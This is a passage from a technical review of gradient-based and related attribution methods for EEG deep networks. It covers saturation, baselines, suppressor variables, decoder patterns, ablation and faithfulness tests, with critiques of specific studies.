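R_i = Σ_j [a_i·w_ij / Σ_m a_m·w_mj] · R_j.

Here w_ij is the weight from signal i to signal j. Sundararajan and colleagues group this method with DeepLIFT, as methods that avoid flat regions by taking large steps. But Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje note that the original rules equal gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor. In the capped sum, all the relevance goes to the constant 1 in z = 1 − h, and both filters receive 0.

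Later versions use other rules, such as the αβ rule, which separates positive from negative terms and, with α = 1 and β = 0, keeps only the positive ones. With these settings, the two filters still receive 0, but they receive 0.5 each if the network computes the same score using the formula (a1 + a2) − max(0, a1 + a2 − 1).

| Measure, with both activations at 1 | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
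| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in score when only this filter is removed | 0 | 0 |
| Original relevance propagation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT rescale rule, zero reference | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### What completeness guarantees

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both satisfy completeness, meaning that the contributions of all signals in a layer add up to the score minus the score at the baseline. In the example, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0. If the score differs from its baseline value, at least one signal must have a nonzero contribution, so the contributions cannot all be zero, as gradients can be in a saturated network.

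Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how it is divided among the signals. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that integrating along any path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness. A path that raises a1 to 1 before a2 gives contributions of 1 and 0, and the opposite order gives 0 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it treats interchangeable signals alike, and claimed that no other path always does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove that different sets of conditions do uniquely identify the method.

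A contribution also does not predict what happens when a filter is removed. Suppose a network needs two rhythms at once and its score is min(a1, a2), with a1 = 1 and a2 = 3. Integrated gradients assign 1 to the first filter and 0 to the second, because a1 is the smaller value all along the line. Yet removing either filter lowers the score by 1. The Shapley value, which averages a signal's effect over all the orders in which the signals could move from baseline to actual value, is 0.5 for each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between their result and the Shapley value somewhat subjective, but a contribution of 0 for the second filter would seriously mislead someone deciding which filters to delete.

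### A neutral value for a band-passed signal

Every contribution also depends on the baseline. Zero is the usual choice for time series, according to *TIMING* (2025), and *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes the baseline as the absence of a signal. Zero seems natural for the output of a band-pass filter because the output averages about zero and the line from zero to the recorded output contains the same oscillation at increasing amplitudes.

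A zero baseline is extreme in terms of power, however, because EEG always contains some activity in every band. Suppose the left-hand score is minus the mu power, measured as the mean square of a filter's output. Integrated gradients then give the filter a contribution of −(P − P⁰), where P is the power in the trial and P⁰ the power in the baseline, even if the two waves are out of phase. The earlier left-hand trial had a power of 0.2, against an average of 2. Its contribution is −0.2 with a zero baseline and 1.8 with a baseline recording of average power, which makes the same correction as subtracting the average contribution.

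Averaging many recordings does not provide such a baseline, because their waves peak at different times and largely cancel, leaving an average waveform that is again close to zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises a similar concern about physical systems, where a mean state that never occurs may be a problem for a model trained on real states. It also describes having to choose a baseline as an advantage, because the choice makes the user's question explicit.

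*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used zero and random noise as baselines to explain networks that detect depression. The noise has the mean and variance of the training data, so it preserves the overall amplitude of EEG but destroys its patterns over time. If the noise values are independent of each other, the noise has equal power at all frequencies. EEG has more power at low frequencies, so its power would be above the baseline's in low bands and below it in high bands, which would affect any comparison between bands.

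Real recordings avoid this problem. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT contributions over many reference inputs. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that this divides up the difference between the input's score and the average score of the references. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje advise users to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For EEG recorded during imagined left-hand movement, using resting EEG as the reference would show what distinguishes the movement from rest, while using right-hand trials would show what distinguishes it from imagined right-hand movement.

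### DeepLIFT in patients with disorders of consciousness

The choice of reference affects the main result of *Revealing EEG signatures of intervention in disorder of consciousness using artificial intelligence*, a clinical study by Borra, Bonsangue and colleagues published online in November 2025. They used nearly the same sinc network as in 2020 but replaced plain gradients with DeepLIFT, citing a benchmark on EEG networks. They studied nine patients who were in a minimally conscious state, which means they show some signs of awareness, after traumatic brain injuries. Each patient received ten 40-minute sessions of weak electrical stimulation over the motor cortex.

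The researchers recorded 15 minutes of resting EEG from 27 electrodes on up to four days: two weeks before treatment, one day before, after five sessions and after ten. On the same days, clinicians rated the patients on a standard behavioural scale. Seven patients had a higher average rating on the two later days, by 1 to 2.5 points, and two did not.

For each patient, the network learned to tell two-second segments recorded before treatment from segments recorded during or after it. Five-fold cross-validation, which trains five networks and tests each on a different fifth of the segments, gave 45 networks. Their mean AUC was 0.95. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random segment recorded during or after treatment a higher score than a random segment recorded before it, so guessing would give 0.5.

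Each model had 32 sinc filters with centre frequencies between 1 and 13 Hz. Borra and colleagues used DeepLIFT to compute how much the filters' outputs contributed to the "after" class, using only test segments from that class. They averaged these contributions over electrodes, time and segments without taking absolute values, which gave one signed relevance per filter. They then assigned each filter's relevance to every frequency in its passband, summed the values over the filters, divided by 32 and averaged the result within each frequency band.

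This procedure solves some problems with the 2020 ranking. Two identical filters with half the effect each now together count as much as one filter with the full effect. The signed average also measures the strength of an oscillation. If a signal alternates between 1 and −1 before the ELU and the reference is 0, the contributions are 1 and −0.63. They average 0.18, the value that pooling passes on. But a filter 5 Hz wide now counts more towards its band than a filter 2 Hz wide with the same relevance.

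The network's design also removes most of the disagreements between methods. The bands stay separate up to the final layer and pass through a single ELU, so the score before the softmax is a sum of separate terms, one per sinc filter. Two filters therefore cannot mask each other as they do in the capped sum. Once a baseline is chosen, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and replacing one filter's output with its baseline all give that filter the same total.

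In the seven patients who improved, both alpha bands had significantly positive relevance, highest in high alpha (11–15 Hz), while delta and theta were near zero. In the two who did not improve, delta and theta were positive and high alpha was negative. High-alpha relevance had a correlation of 0.6 with clinical improvement, and no other band had a significant correlation.

A conventional analysis of the same recordings found matching changes in power. Alpha power rose by up to 50% in the group that improved. In the other group, power rose by up to 150% at low frequencies and fell by up to 25% above about 6 Hz. This agreement makes it likely that the networks used these changes. One mildly improving patient was an exception, with positive alpha relevance but falling alpha power over most of the scalp. Borra and colleagues then found that low-alpha power rose at an electrode with a large weight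 in the network. Because they selected the electrode after seeing the mismatch, this is only weak support.

The signs of the relevance values depend on the reference, which Borra and colleagues do not name. Suppose alpha power falls from 3 to 1 during treatment and the "after" score is minus the alpha power. Alpha's relevance is −1 with a zero reference, but −1 − (−3) = 2 with the pre-treatment recordings as the reference, because the drop is evidence for "after". With the pre-treatment reference, alpha's relevance would be positive whether a patient's alpha power rose or fell. The reported signs follow the direction of the power changes, which suggests a reference near zero.

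The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears because Borra and colleagues counted each cross-validation fold as a separate observation. The two patients who did not improve supplied ten data points, and the other seven supplied 35. Folds from one patient share a clinical score and most of their training data, so they are far from independent. A correlation of 0.6 has a p-value below 0.001 with 45 independent observations but about 0.09 with nine, before any correction for testing four bands. Averaging each patient's folds first might change the correlation, but the sample would still be nine people.

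The two classes also come from different days, and EEG differs between days for many reasons, including the position of the electrode cap. Borra and colleagues pooled two days in each class to reduce such effects, but these effects can be strong. In their appendix, networks trained to tell apart the two days before treatment reached a mean AUC of 0.974, higher than for the treatment, even though six of the eight patients in this analysis had not improved between those days. An AUC of 0.95 is therefore no evidence of a treatment effect, although Borra and colleagues see the similar relevance patterns in the two analyses as a sign that the method also detects spontaneous recovery. A better test would be to train each network on one day from before treatment and one from after, then test it on the other two days.

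### Removing groups of filters

Ablation also measures a large change, and removing filters in groups can reveal dependence that removing them one at a time misses. A layer of 30 filters has more than a billion possible groups, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. In *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* (2022), Ellis, Miller and Calhoun grouped filters by their spectra, which puts near-duplicates together. Their network assigned 30-second segments from one EEG electrode to five sleep stages, and its first layer had 30 unconstrained filters, each two seconds long. A clustering algorithm sorted the filters into a group of three for mainly lower beta, a group of 16 for mixed but mostly higher frequencies, and a group of 11 for mainly delta and low theta.

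The researchers set each cluster to zero, a method called ablation, and measured the change in the F1 score, which combines the share of a stage's segments that the network identifies with the share of its labels for that stage that are correct. They also computed relevance propagation with the αβ rule, keeping only positive relevance. Both methods ranked the slow cluster highest for the two deeper non-REM stages and for REM sleep, but they disagreed about wakefulness and the lightest sleep stage. Part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers adjusted the relevance scores for cluster size but not the ablation results. They multiplied the relevance of the 16-filter cluster by 0.47 and that of the three-filter cluster by 0.9.

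Next, Ellis, Miller and Calhoun removed one frequency band at a time from the filters in a cluster. The effects of removing single bands did not add up to the effect of removing the whole cluster, and no single band had much effect on the detection of wakefulness. They suggest that the network may recognize wakefulness by the shapes of waves rather than by frequency bands. Redundancy would produce the same result, as in the capped sum, where removing either signal alone has no effect but removing both has a large one. Removing pairs of bands would help distinguish the two explanations.

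Ablation has its own weakness because it gives the later layers signals unlike those in training. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may then drop only because the input differs from the training data. Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2021) avoided altering inputs for this reason in *A Gradient-based Spectral Explainability Method for EEG Deep Learning Classifiers*. They computed a sleep-staging network's relevance values for the original recordings, then analysed those values by frequency. They found that delta, beta and gamma were the most important bands overall.

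### Learning which frequency bands are enough

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, look for a small set of frequency bands that preserves a prediction. Their method splits the input X with a bank of L band-pass filters h_l and recombines the bands using a mask with one value between 0 and 1 per band:

X_M = Σ_l m_l · (h_l * X).

The asterisk stands for convolution, and a mask value of 0 removes a band. Gradient descent adjusts the mask for each recording while the network stays fixed. The objective penalizes any loss of confidence in the original prediction and any average mask value above about 0.1. Because the filter bank sits in front of the network, the method also works for networks without interpretable filters.

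A mask of this kind identifies sufficient bands, whereas ablation identifies necessary ones. If the two signals in the capped sum were frequency bands, the masks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would all keep the score at 1 with the same penalty, so the result would depend on where the optimization starts. A band can therefore have a low mask value even if the network uses it.

To compare methods, Brüsch and colleagues kept only the 10% of frequency components that each method ranked highest and recorded the average probability of the correct class:

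| Method | Spoken digits | Heartbeats (ECG) | Sleep stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Plain gradient | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| FLEXtime | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Integrated gradients did much better than plain gradients on digits and sleep, as expected if saturation matters in these networks. FLEXtime did best on all three tasks, but the test is biased towards it because its masks are trained to preserve the prediction with few bands, and Brüsch and colleagues chose its settings by the same score on separate data. On heartbeats, both gradient methods did worse than a random choice. The network may predict the same class whenever most of the signal is missing, in which case the score is weak evidence of which frequencies it normally uses.

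A single recording of a spoken "six" provides more direct evidence. FLEXtime marked high frequencies as well as low ones, and the network still recognized the digit when Brüsch and colleagues gave it only the high frequencies. For the second stage of non-REM sleep, both FLEXtime and integrated gradients peaked near 3 and 13 Hz. The upper peak matches sleep spindles, short bursts at 12 to 14 Hz that characterize this stage.

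The way a band is removed also matters. Setting Fourier components to zero cuts the spectrum off abruptly, which adds oscillations to parts of the recording where the original had none. Brüsch and colleagues show this for a band from 124 to 130 Hz in a recording of a spoken word, and their smoother band-pass filters avoid it. But even with a smooth filter, removing all alpha activity leaves a recording that is unlike real EEG.

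### Relevance propagation in an EEG foundation model

Newer EEG networks often have no first layer of band-pass filters. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) applies relevance propagation to LaBraM, a network with 5.8 million parameters that other researchers had pretrained on 2,500 hours of EEG. LaBraM passes one-second pieces of each electrode's signal through convolutions and then through 12 attention layers, which combine information across electrodes and times. Relevance propagation needs special rules for attention. It gives a value for each electrode and time point, not for each frequency band.

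Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues first tested a task where they knew what to expect, detecting heartbeats from their electrical traces in EEG. The relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode nearest the heart. They then trained the network five times to tell left from right fist movements, both real and imagined. Two runs reached over 70% accuracy on new people, and the other three stayed near chance. Models that failed to generalize had high relevance around the eyes. The researchers suspect that these models had learned from eye movements, because the cue appeared on the left or right of the screen. Even the successful runs relied on electrodes at the temples, which are closer to brain areas for eye and face movements than to those for the hands.

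The maps from different runs often had the same pattern with all the signs reversed, so the researchers interpreted only the size of the relevance. Their maps therefore cannot show whether activity at an electrode favours left or right. The study of minimally conscious patients depends on this kind of information.

In the best run, the electrodes' signals were replaced with an average signal, one electrode at a time, in the order set by relevance propagation. Over ten steps, the score moved towards neutral by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.34 when gradient times input set the order and 0.05 for a random order. This version of relevance propagation is not equivalent to gradient times input because its rules for the convolutional layers give more weight to positive terms.

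They also retrained the network 20 times without ten electrodes near the temples, and mean accuracy fell from 66% to 58%. With only those ten electrodes, it was 64%. Retraining avoids unnatural inputs because the network learns from recordings that lack the removed electrodes. But it measures how much information the remaining electrodes can supply, which may differ from what the original network used.

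## What an influential filter does and does not say about the data

High sensitivity means that the network's score changes when the filter's output changes. Papers often also claim that the filter's frequency band carries information about the class, but a network can be sensitive to a band that carries none. It can also be insensitive to a band that carries a lot.

### Decoder weights and signal patterns

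Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this argument for linear decoders of brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A decoder, which they call a backward model, computes the signal of interest from the measurements. A forward model describes how strongly that signal is present in each measurement, and they call these strengths the pattern.

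Suppose s is a signal that depends on the class, n is noise, and the two are independent with a variance of 1. The measurements are

x1 = s + n and x2 = n.

The second measurement, x2, contains no information about the class. The best decoder is still x1 − x2, because subtracting x2 removes the noise from x1 and leaves exactly s. The decoder's sensitivities to x1 and x2 are 1 and −1, so a ranking by absolute value places the two measurements equally.

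Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern. Here x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so the two entries are

2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 and 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0.

The pattern (1, 0) correctly places the signal in x1 alone. Each entry is the covariance between one measurement and the decoder's output. For a decoder with several outputs, the formula is A = Σ_x·W·Σ_s⁻¹, where W contains the weights, Σ_x is the covariance of the measurements and Σ_s is the covariance of the outputs. Haufe and colleagues prove that A gives the only forward model whose leftover noise is uncorrelated with the outputs.

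The uninformative measurement can even get the larger weight. In another example from the same paper, two classes differ in their average value of x1 but not of x2, and the noise in x1 is correlated with the noise in x2. The optimal classifier weights x2 twice as heavily as x1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x1 alone and 0.04 for x2.

The opposite error is to conclude from zero sensitivity that a signal is uninformative. If x1 = s and x2 = s + n, the best decoder of s uses only x1, so its sensitivity to x2 is zero, although x2 on its own predicts half the variance of s.

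This argument applies to any features, including band power. For example, x1 could be the logarithm of mu power, which changes with the imagined movement and with the overall strength of the recording, and x2 the logarithm of power in a band that changes only with the overall strength. A network that subtracts one from the other would be sensitive to both bands. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about time. A classifier that compares activity before and after a stimulus gives the earlier interval a large weight, even though that interval may contain no information about the stimulus.

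In 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, the signal occupied two corners of an 8 × 8 grid, and a stronger distractor occupied one of those corners and a third corner. The weights of a logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to at most 0.76, while the corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. In the corner with only the distractor, the weights were large and varied little between datasets, so a significance test would have found them significant.

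### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. It is independent of the class but improves the prediction because it helps to remove noise from another variable. The decoder x1 − x2 shows how different measures treat it:

| Measure | x1 = s + n | x2 = n |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation, if s = 1 and n = 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Rise in mean squared error when set to zero | 2 | 1 |
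| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the variance of s that it predicts alone | 50% | 0% |

Ablation measures how much the decoder relies on a signal. The decoder does rely on x2, the suppressor, so ablation also scores x2 as important and cannot correct a gradient ranking on this point.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many attribution methods on a problem of this kind. The class shifts the average of x1 only, and the noise in x1 and x2 has standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. Whenever c is not zero, plain gradients, integrated gradients, ablation, random shuffling of a variable's values, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor, x2. The pattern and methods based on the average score at each value of a variable assign it none. Wilming and colleagues attribute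 the difference to the successful methods' use of correlations between variables in the data, while most of the others use only the model.

Their formula for the optimal weights also shows when a suppressor matters most:

w2/w1 = −c·s1/s2.

With a noise correlation of 0.1 and equal standard deviations, the suppressor's weight is a tenth of the other weight. With a correlation of 0.5 and a suppressor that is eight times quieter, its weight is four times the other weight. Quiet frequency bands can therefore rank misleadingly high for two reasons: this effect and their tendency to have large derivatives, as explained earlier.

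Multiplying each sensitivity by the standard deviation of its signal reduces the problem. In this two-variable model, the suppressor's product is always smaller than |c| times the informative signal's. In the example with the doubled weight, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.43. The suppressor then ranks below the informative signal, though its product is still not zero. This ranking is not guaranteed in a network with many correlated filters.

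A suppressor does carry information, since anyone who knows x1 can predict the class better by also knowing x2. An engineer choosing which electrodes to keep on a cap should therefore keep the suppressor, but a neuroscientist asking where or at what frequency the brain responds should leave it out. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can have no effect on the target in the real world. For example, stimulating the brain at a suppressor's frequency might change the network's output for a patient without changing the patient's condition.

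A ranking does not show how many of its top filters are suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but it describes their effect in practice as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. A direct check is to train a classifier on one band alone. If the classifier does better than chance on new trials, the band carries information by itself.

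### The correction in nonlinear networks

The covariance formula requires one fixed set of weights, but in a nonlinear network the gradient changes from trial to trial. Haufe and colleagues expected an exact formula for the nonlinear case to exist only in special cases.

The 2020 network of Borra and colleagues contains such a case, because its class scores are linear in the 960 pooled values. The pattern for the decision between left and right hand is the covariance, across trials, between each pooled value and z_L − z_R, which can be computed without gradients. The same calculation would fail on the raw filter outputs because the phase of an oscillation varies between trials. The oscillation's value at any given moment is therefore nearly uncorrelated with the score, even if the score depends entirely on the oscillation's power.

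A pattern computed this way shows which bands vary with the network's score. If the score is partly noise, bands that contain the noise will also appear in the pattern, so Haufe and colleagues advise checking the decoder's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. They also show that for ordinary least-squares decoders the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each measurement and the class label. A researcher who only wants to know which bands differ between the classes can therefore compare band power directly, without a network.

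*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies the correction separately around each input for networks that are nonlinear throughout. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates the network near the input with a linear model. It then computes the covariance between each variable and the linear model's output, giving more weight to training examples close to the input.

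They illustrate it with two signals, s1 and s2, and a noise source d, all independent. The variables are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class is the sign of s1·s2. The best score is

(x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3) = s1·s2.

For a trial with s1 = 2 and s2 = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3). The largest entry belongs to x3, the suppressor, which contains only noise. If all three sources have a variance of 1, multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix gives (−1, 2, 0), so the entry for x3 becomes zero.

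Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for neighbourhoods of any width, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a narrow neighbourhood the variables are almost uncorrelated, so the correction has little effect. Weighting the training examples by a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the input changes the pattern to (−0.25, 0.75, 0.5), and the suppressor again outranks x1. A wide neighbourhood avoids this but fits a curved function less well.

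PatternLocal outperformed other methods on artificial images with planted shapes and correlated background noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method on separate images from the same benchmark, for which they knew the correct regions. With EEG, the correct regions are not known, so the width of the neighbourhood would be a guess. Gjølbye and colleagues also report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two earlier extensions of the correction to deep networks, had shown weaknesses on nonlinear problems of this kind.

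Patterns can also miss informative variables. In this example, x1 and x2 together contain all the information about the class, but over all trials neither is correlated with s1·s2, so an overall pattern would be zero for every variable. The same would happen in EEG if the class depended on whether alpha and beta power change in the same direction or in opposite directions. Training on each band alone would also miss this relationship, because a classifier needs both bands to find it.

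### Filters that share a passband

When filters overlap, the ranking of individual filters depends on chance. Suppose two filters have the same output u, and the score is w1·u + w2·u. Only the sum of the weights affects the predictions, so if the best sum is 0.8, weights of 0.7 and 0.1 predict as well as weights of 0.1 and 0.7, but rank the filters in the opposite order.

The classification error has the same derivative with respect to both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step and their difference stays at its random initial value. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 in one training run and at −0.1 and 0.3 in another, they end at 0.6 and 0.2 in the first and at 0.2 and 0.6 in the second. The two networks make identical predictions, but the filters rank in opposite orders. A penalty on squared weights would pull both weights towards 0.4.

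The problem is milder when passbands overlap only partly. In a linear regression on two variables with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this factor is 5.3. Small differences between training sets can then shift weight from one filter to its neighbour.

Adding the filters' signed effects at each frequency, as in the DeepLIFT study of minimally conscious patients, removes most of this arbitrariness and gives 0.8 in both runs. Absolute values must be taken only after the addition, because weights of 1.8 and −1 also sum to 0.8 but have an average absolute value of 1.4.

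The evidence on stability is indirect. Haufe and colleagues found in simulations that decoder weights varied much more between datasets than the corresponding patterns did. They also report from experience that recordings of the same person in the same session often yield considerably different weights but fairly stable patterns. Both comparisons use different data, whereas the argument about overlapping filters concerns repeated training on the same data. The relevance maps of Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues are closer to that case. Their signs often flipped between training runs, but the maps show electrodes, not filters.

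Borra et al. and Zhao, Liang et al. each ranked the bands using one trained network per person, so their results cannot show how much the order would change with retraining. Repeating the analysis with ten random initializations would take little compute for networks of this size. If retraining changed the order of the filters but not that of the bands, overlapping filters would be the likely reason. A stable order would still not prove that the top band is informative, because the false weights in the simulated distractor corner were also stable.

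### Dependence between time points

Values of a time series also depend on one another over time. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), posted in July, examines whether attribution methods can tell a direct effect of an early value from an effect that passes through a later one. It uses series with two time steps and three simple forecasting formulas:

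- f1 = β·x2
- f2 = β·x2 + γ·x1
- f3 = β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1)

For f1 and f2, the data follow x2 = δ·x1 + ε, where ε is random noise. The early value x1 helps predict f1, but only because it influences x2. It also affects f2 directly. The data for f3 have no noise, so x2 always equals δ·x1, the bracket is always zero, and f3 gives the same forecasts as f1. The paper therefore counts a method as correct if it gives x1 a score of zero under f1 and f3 and a positive score under f2.

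| Score for x1 | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP and ShapTime estimate Shapley values, and ShapTime does so specifically for time series. FIT replaces a value with one that is plausible given the rest of the series, and Dynamask replaces values with substitutes such as local averages.

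Gradients pass the test for mediated effects because the derivative with respect to x1 is zero under f1, as it should be for a formula that does not contain x1. The paper's text contradicts its numbers by listing gradient saliency among the methods that confuse direct and mediated effects. However, the zero derivative would mislead someone who wanted to know about the data, since x1 does help to predict the outcome.

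Gradients fail only under f3, where the derivative is −γ·δ, and only as a description of how the forecast varies over the recorded data. They still describe the formula correctly, because if a faulty sensor changed x1 but not x2, the output of f3 would change and the output of f1 would not.

For f3, the criterion removes the link from x1 to the forecast because x1 adds nothing once x2 is known. But x2 also adds nothing once x1 is known, so by the same rule neither value affects the forecast. Methods that condition on the other values can produce this kind of error in practice. FIT gave x1 a score of zero even under f2, where x1 has a direct effect.

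The experiments involve linear formulas and forecasting, not trained classifiers, but f3 has a close parallel in band-pass filters. A pure 10 Hz wave sampled at 250 Hz satisfies

a[t+1] − 1.937·a[t] + a[t−1] = 0

at every time step. A network could add any multiple of the left-hand side to a class score without changing the score for such a wave, yet the three derivatives would change by that multiple of 1, −1.937 and 1. Real filter outputs cover a range of frequencies and satisfy the equation only approximately, but this is another way for the average absolute derivative to include reactions to changes that a filter can hardly produce.

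### Agreement with physiology as evidence

Many papers support a ranking by pointing out that it matches known physiology. The argument is that movement changes the mu rhythm and a faulty method would be unlikely to rank the mu band highest, so a ranking that does is probably right.

The physiological premise is usually sound for motor imagery, but it is about the recordings, not the network. A network may classify well using only some of the bands that change with movement. It may also rely on a suppressor, and a correct ranking would then disagree with physiology. The premise is a reason to expect the mu band near the top of the ranking, but a ranking without it there is not necessarily wrong.

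The reported ranking may also result from selection. Researchers choose the layer, the method, the averaging and whose results to display, and they can easily stop once a result looks familiar. Wilming and colleagues describe a pathologist who looks for familiar structures in a heatmap and ignores the unfamiliar ones. They warn that researchers and the developers of explanation methods could reinforce each other's false beliefs in this way.

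Treating an expected result as evidence that a method is sound depends mostly on the assumption that a faulty method would rarely produce it. Suppose a sound method ranks an expected band first 90% of the time. If three of five bands are expected on physiological grounds, a random ranking does so 60% of the time. After seeing an expected band ranked first, someone who initially gave the method a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to only 60%. With a more specific prediction that a random ranking would match 10% of the time, the same success would raise it to 90%. Faulty methods are rarely random, however, and one that favours strong signals would also pick out the alpha range, because alpha activity is strong in EEG.

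Agreement with a prediction is stronger evidence when the prediction is narrow and researchers write it down in advance, and when the method's known biases would favor a different result. The test by Ndir and colleagues uses texts that name the expected frequency and location, so it comes closer to this standard than a high rank for beta does.

### An unexpected feature below 0.5 Hz

Judging explanations by their agreement with physiology also makes discoveries look like mistakes. In *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, Schirrmeister and Ball (2025) built two networks that display learned signals without preselected frequency bands. The task was to distinguish normal from pathological EEG in 2,993 clinical recordings, about half of each kind. Each recording supplied two minutes of data from 21 electrodes, cut into two-second windows.

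The first network, EEG-InvNet, is invertible, so every output corresponds to exactly one input. Its main building block splits a signal into two parts and computes

y1 = x1 + f(x2) and y2 = x2,

where f is a small convolutional network. Subtracting f(y2) from y1 recovers x1, however complicated f is. Training maps the recordings of each class to a bell-shaped cloud of points, and running the network backwards from the centre of a cloud produces a prototype EEG for that class. EEG-InvNet classified 85.5% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 83.4% to 86.2% for four conventional networks.

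The healthy prototype had stronger alpha waves at the back of the head, as expected. The two prototypes also differed in their average level (frequencies of 0.5 Hz or less) at the electrodes above the eyes. Schirrmeister and Ball caution that a feature of a prototype may not predict the class by itself. They therefore optimized the signal at one electrode at a time while filling the other electrodes with real recordings. For the pathological class, this produced large slow waves at the temples, which are a known sign of disease. The classes again differed at the lowest frequencies.

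The second network, EEG-CosNet, is small enough to draw in full. It has 64 spatial filters, each paired with a one-second waveform. The network measures how closely each filtered signal resembles its waveform, averages this over time and multiplies it by a class weight. Schirrmeister and Ball trained it to imitate EEG-InvNet, and it reproduced 88.8% of that network's predictions on the test data. Its scalp maps show the spatial weights multiplied by the electrode covariance, a correction from Haufe and colleagues that makes the maps less likely to highlight electrodes that only cancel noise.

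Schirrmeister and Ball then tested the surprising feature directly by removing everything above 0.5 Hz from the recordings and training new models on the rest. EEG-InvNet and a simple statistical model with three numbers per electrode both reached 75.4% accuracy, and EEG-CosNet reached 75.0%. An ordinary spectral analysis showed larger amplitudes at the front of the head in healthy recordings and at the temples in pathological ones. To their knowledge, nobody had described the frontal difference before.

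These tests show that the lowest frequencies carry information about the class, which a gradient ranking cannot show. They are weaker evidence that the original network used this information, because the tests used new models trained on those frequencies alone. Removing the lowest frequencies from the test recordings and measuring how much accuracy the original network loses would show whether it did.

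A band ranking could have missed the feature. Borra and colleagues ranked only bands above 4 Hz, and a ranking cannot show the importance of frequencies the filter bank does not pass. If the feature had appeared in such a ranking, its disagreement with the literature might have counted against the method.

The feature may come from eye movements rather than the brain. Schirrmeister and Ball suggest that patients with impaired control of their eye muscles may move their eyes less, which would reduce slow signals at the electrodes above the eyes. The band would then be informative about the diagnosis but not about brain rhythms. Recordings with separate eye-movement electrodes could test this explanation.

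## Tests of whether gradient explanations match what the network does

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Agreement with physiology cannot establish this. Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the network or its input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should, or by building data for which they know the answer in advance. They first used most of these tests on image networks.

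### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation of a trained network should change when random weights replace the learned ones. They randomized image networks layer by layer, from the class scores down to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In another test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

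Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the resulting gradients. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they cannot show what a network has learned.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network, the maps from both methods still showed the outline of a bird, and the absolute values ranked the pixels in much the same order as before. With the signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of the input remains in the map whatever the gradients are. Similarly, a filter with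 a strong output tends to have a large absolute contribution even if the later layers are random, so in EEG an average of absolute contributions would favour alpha before any training.

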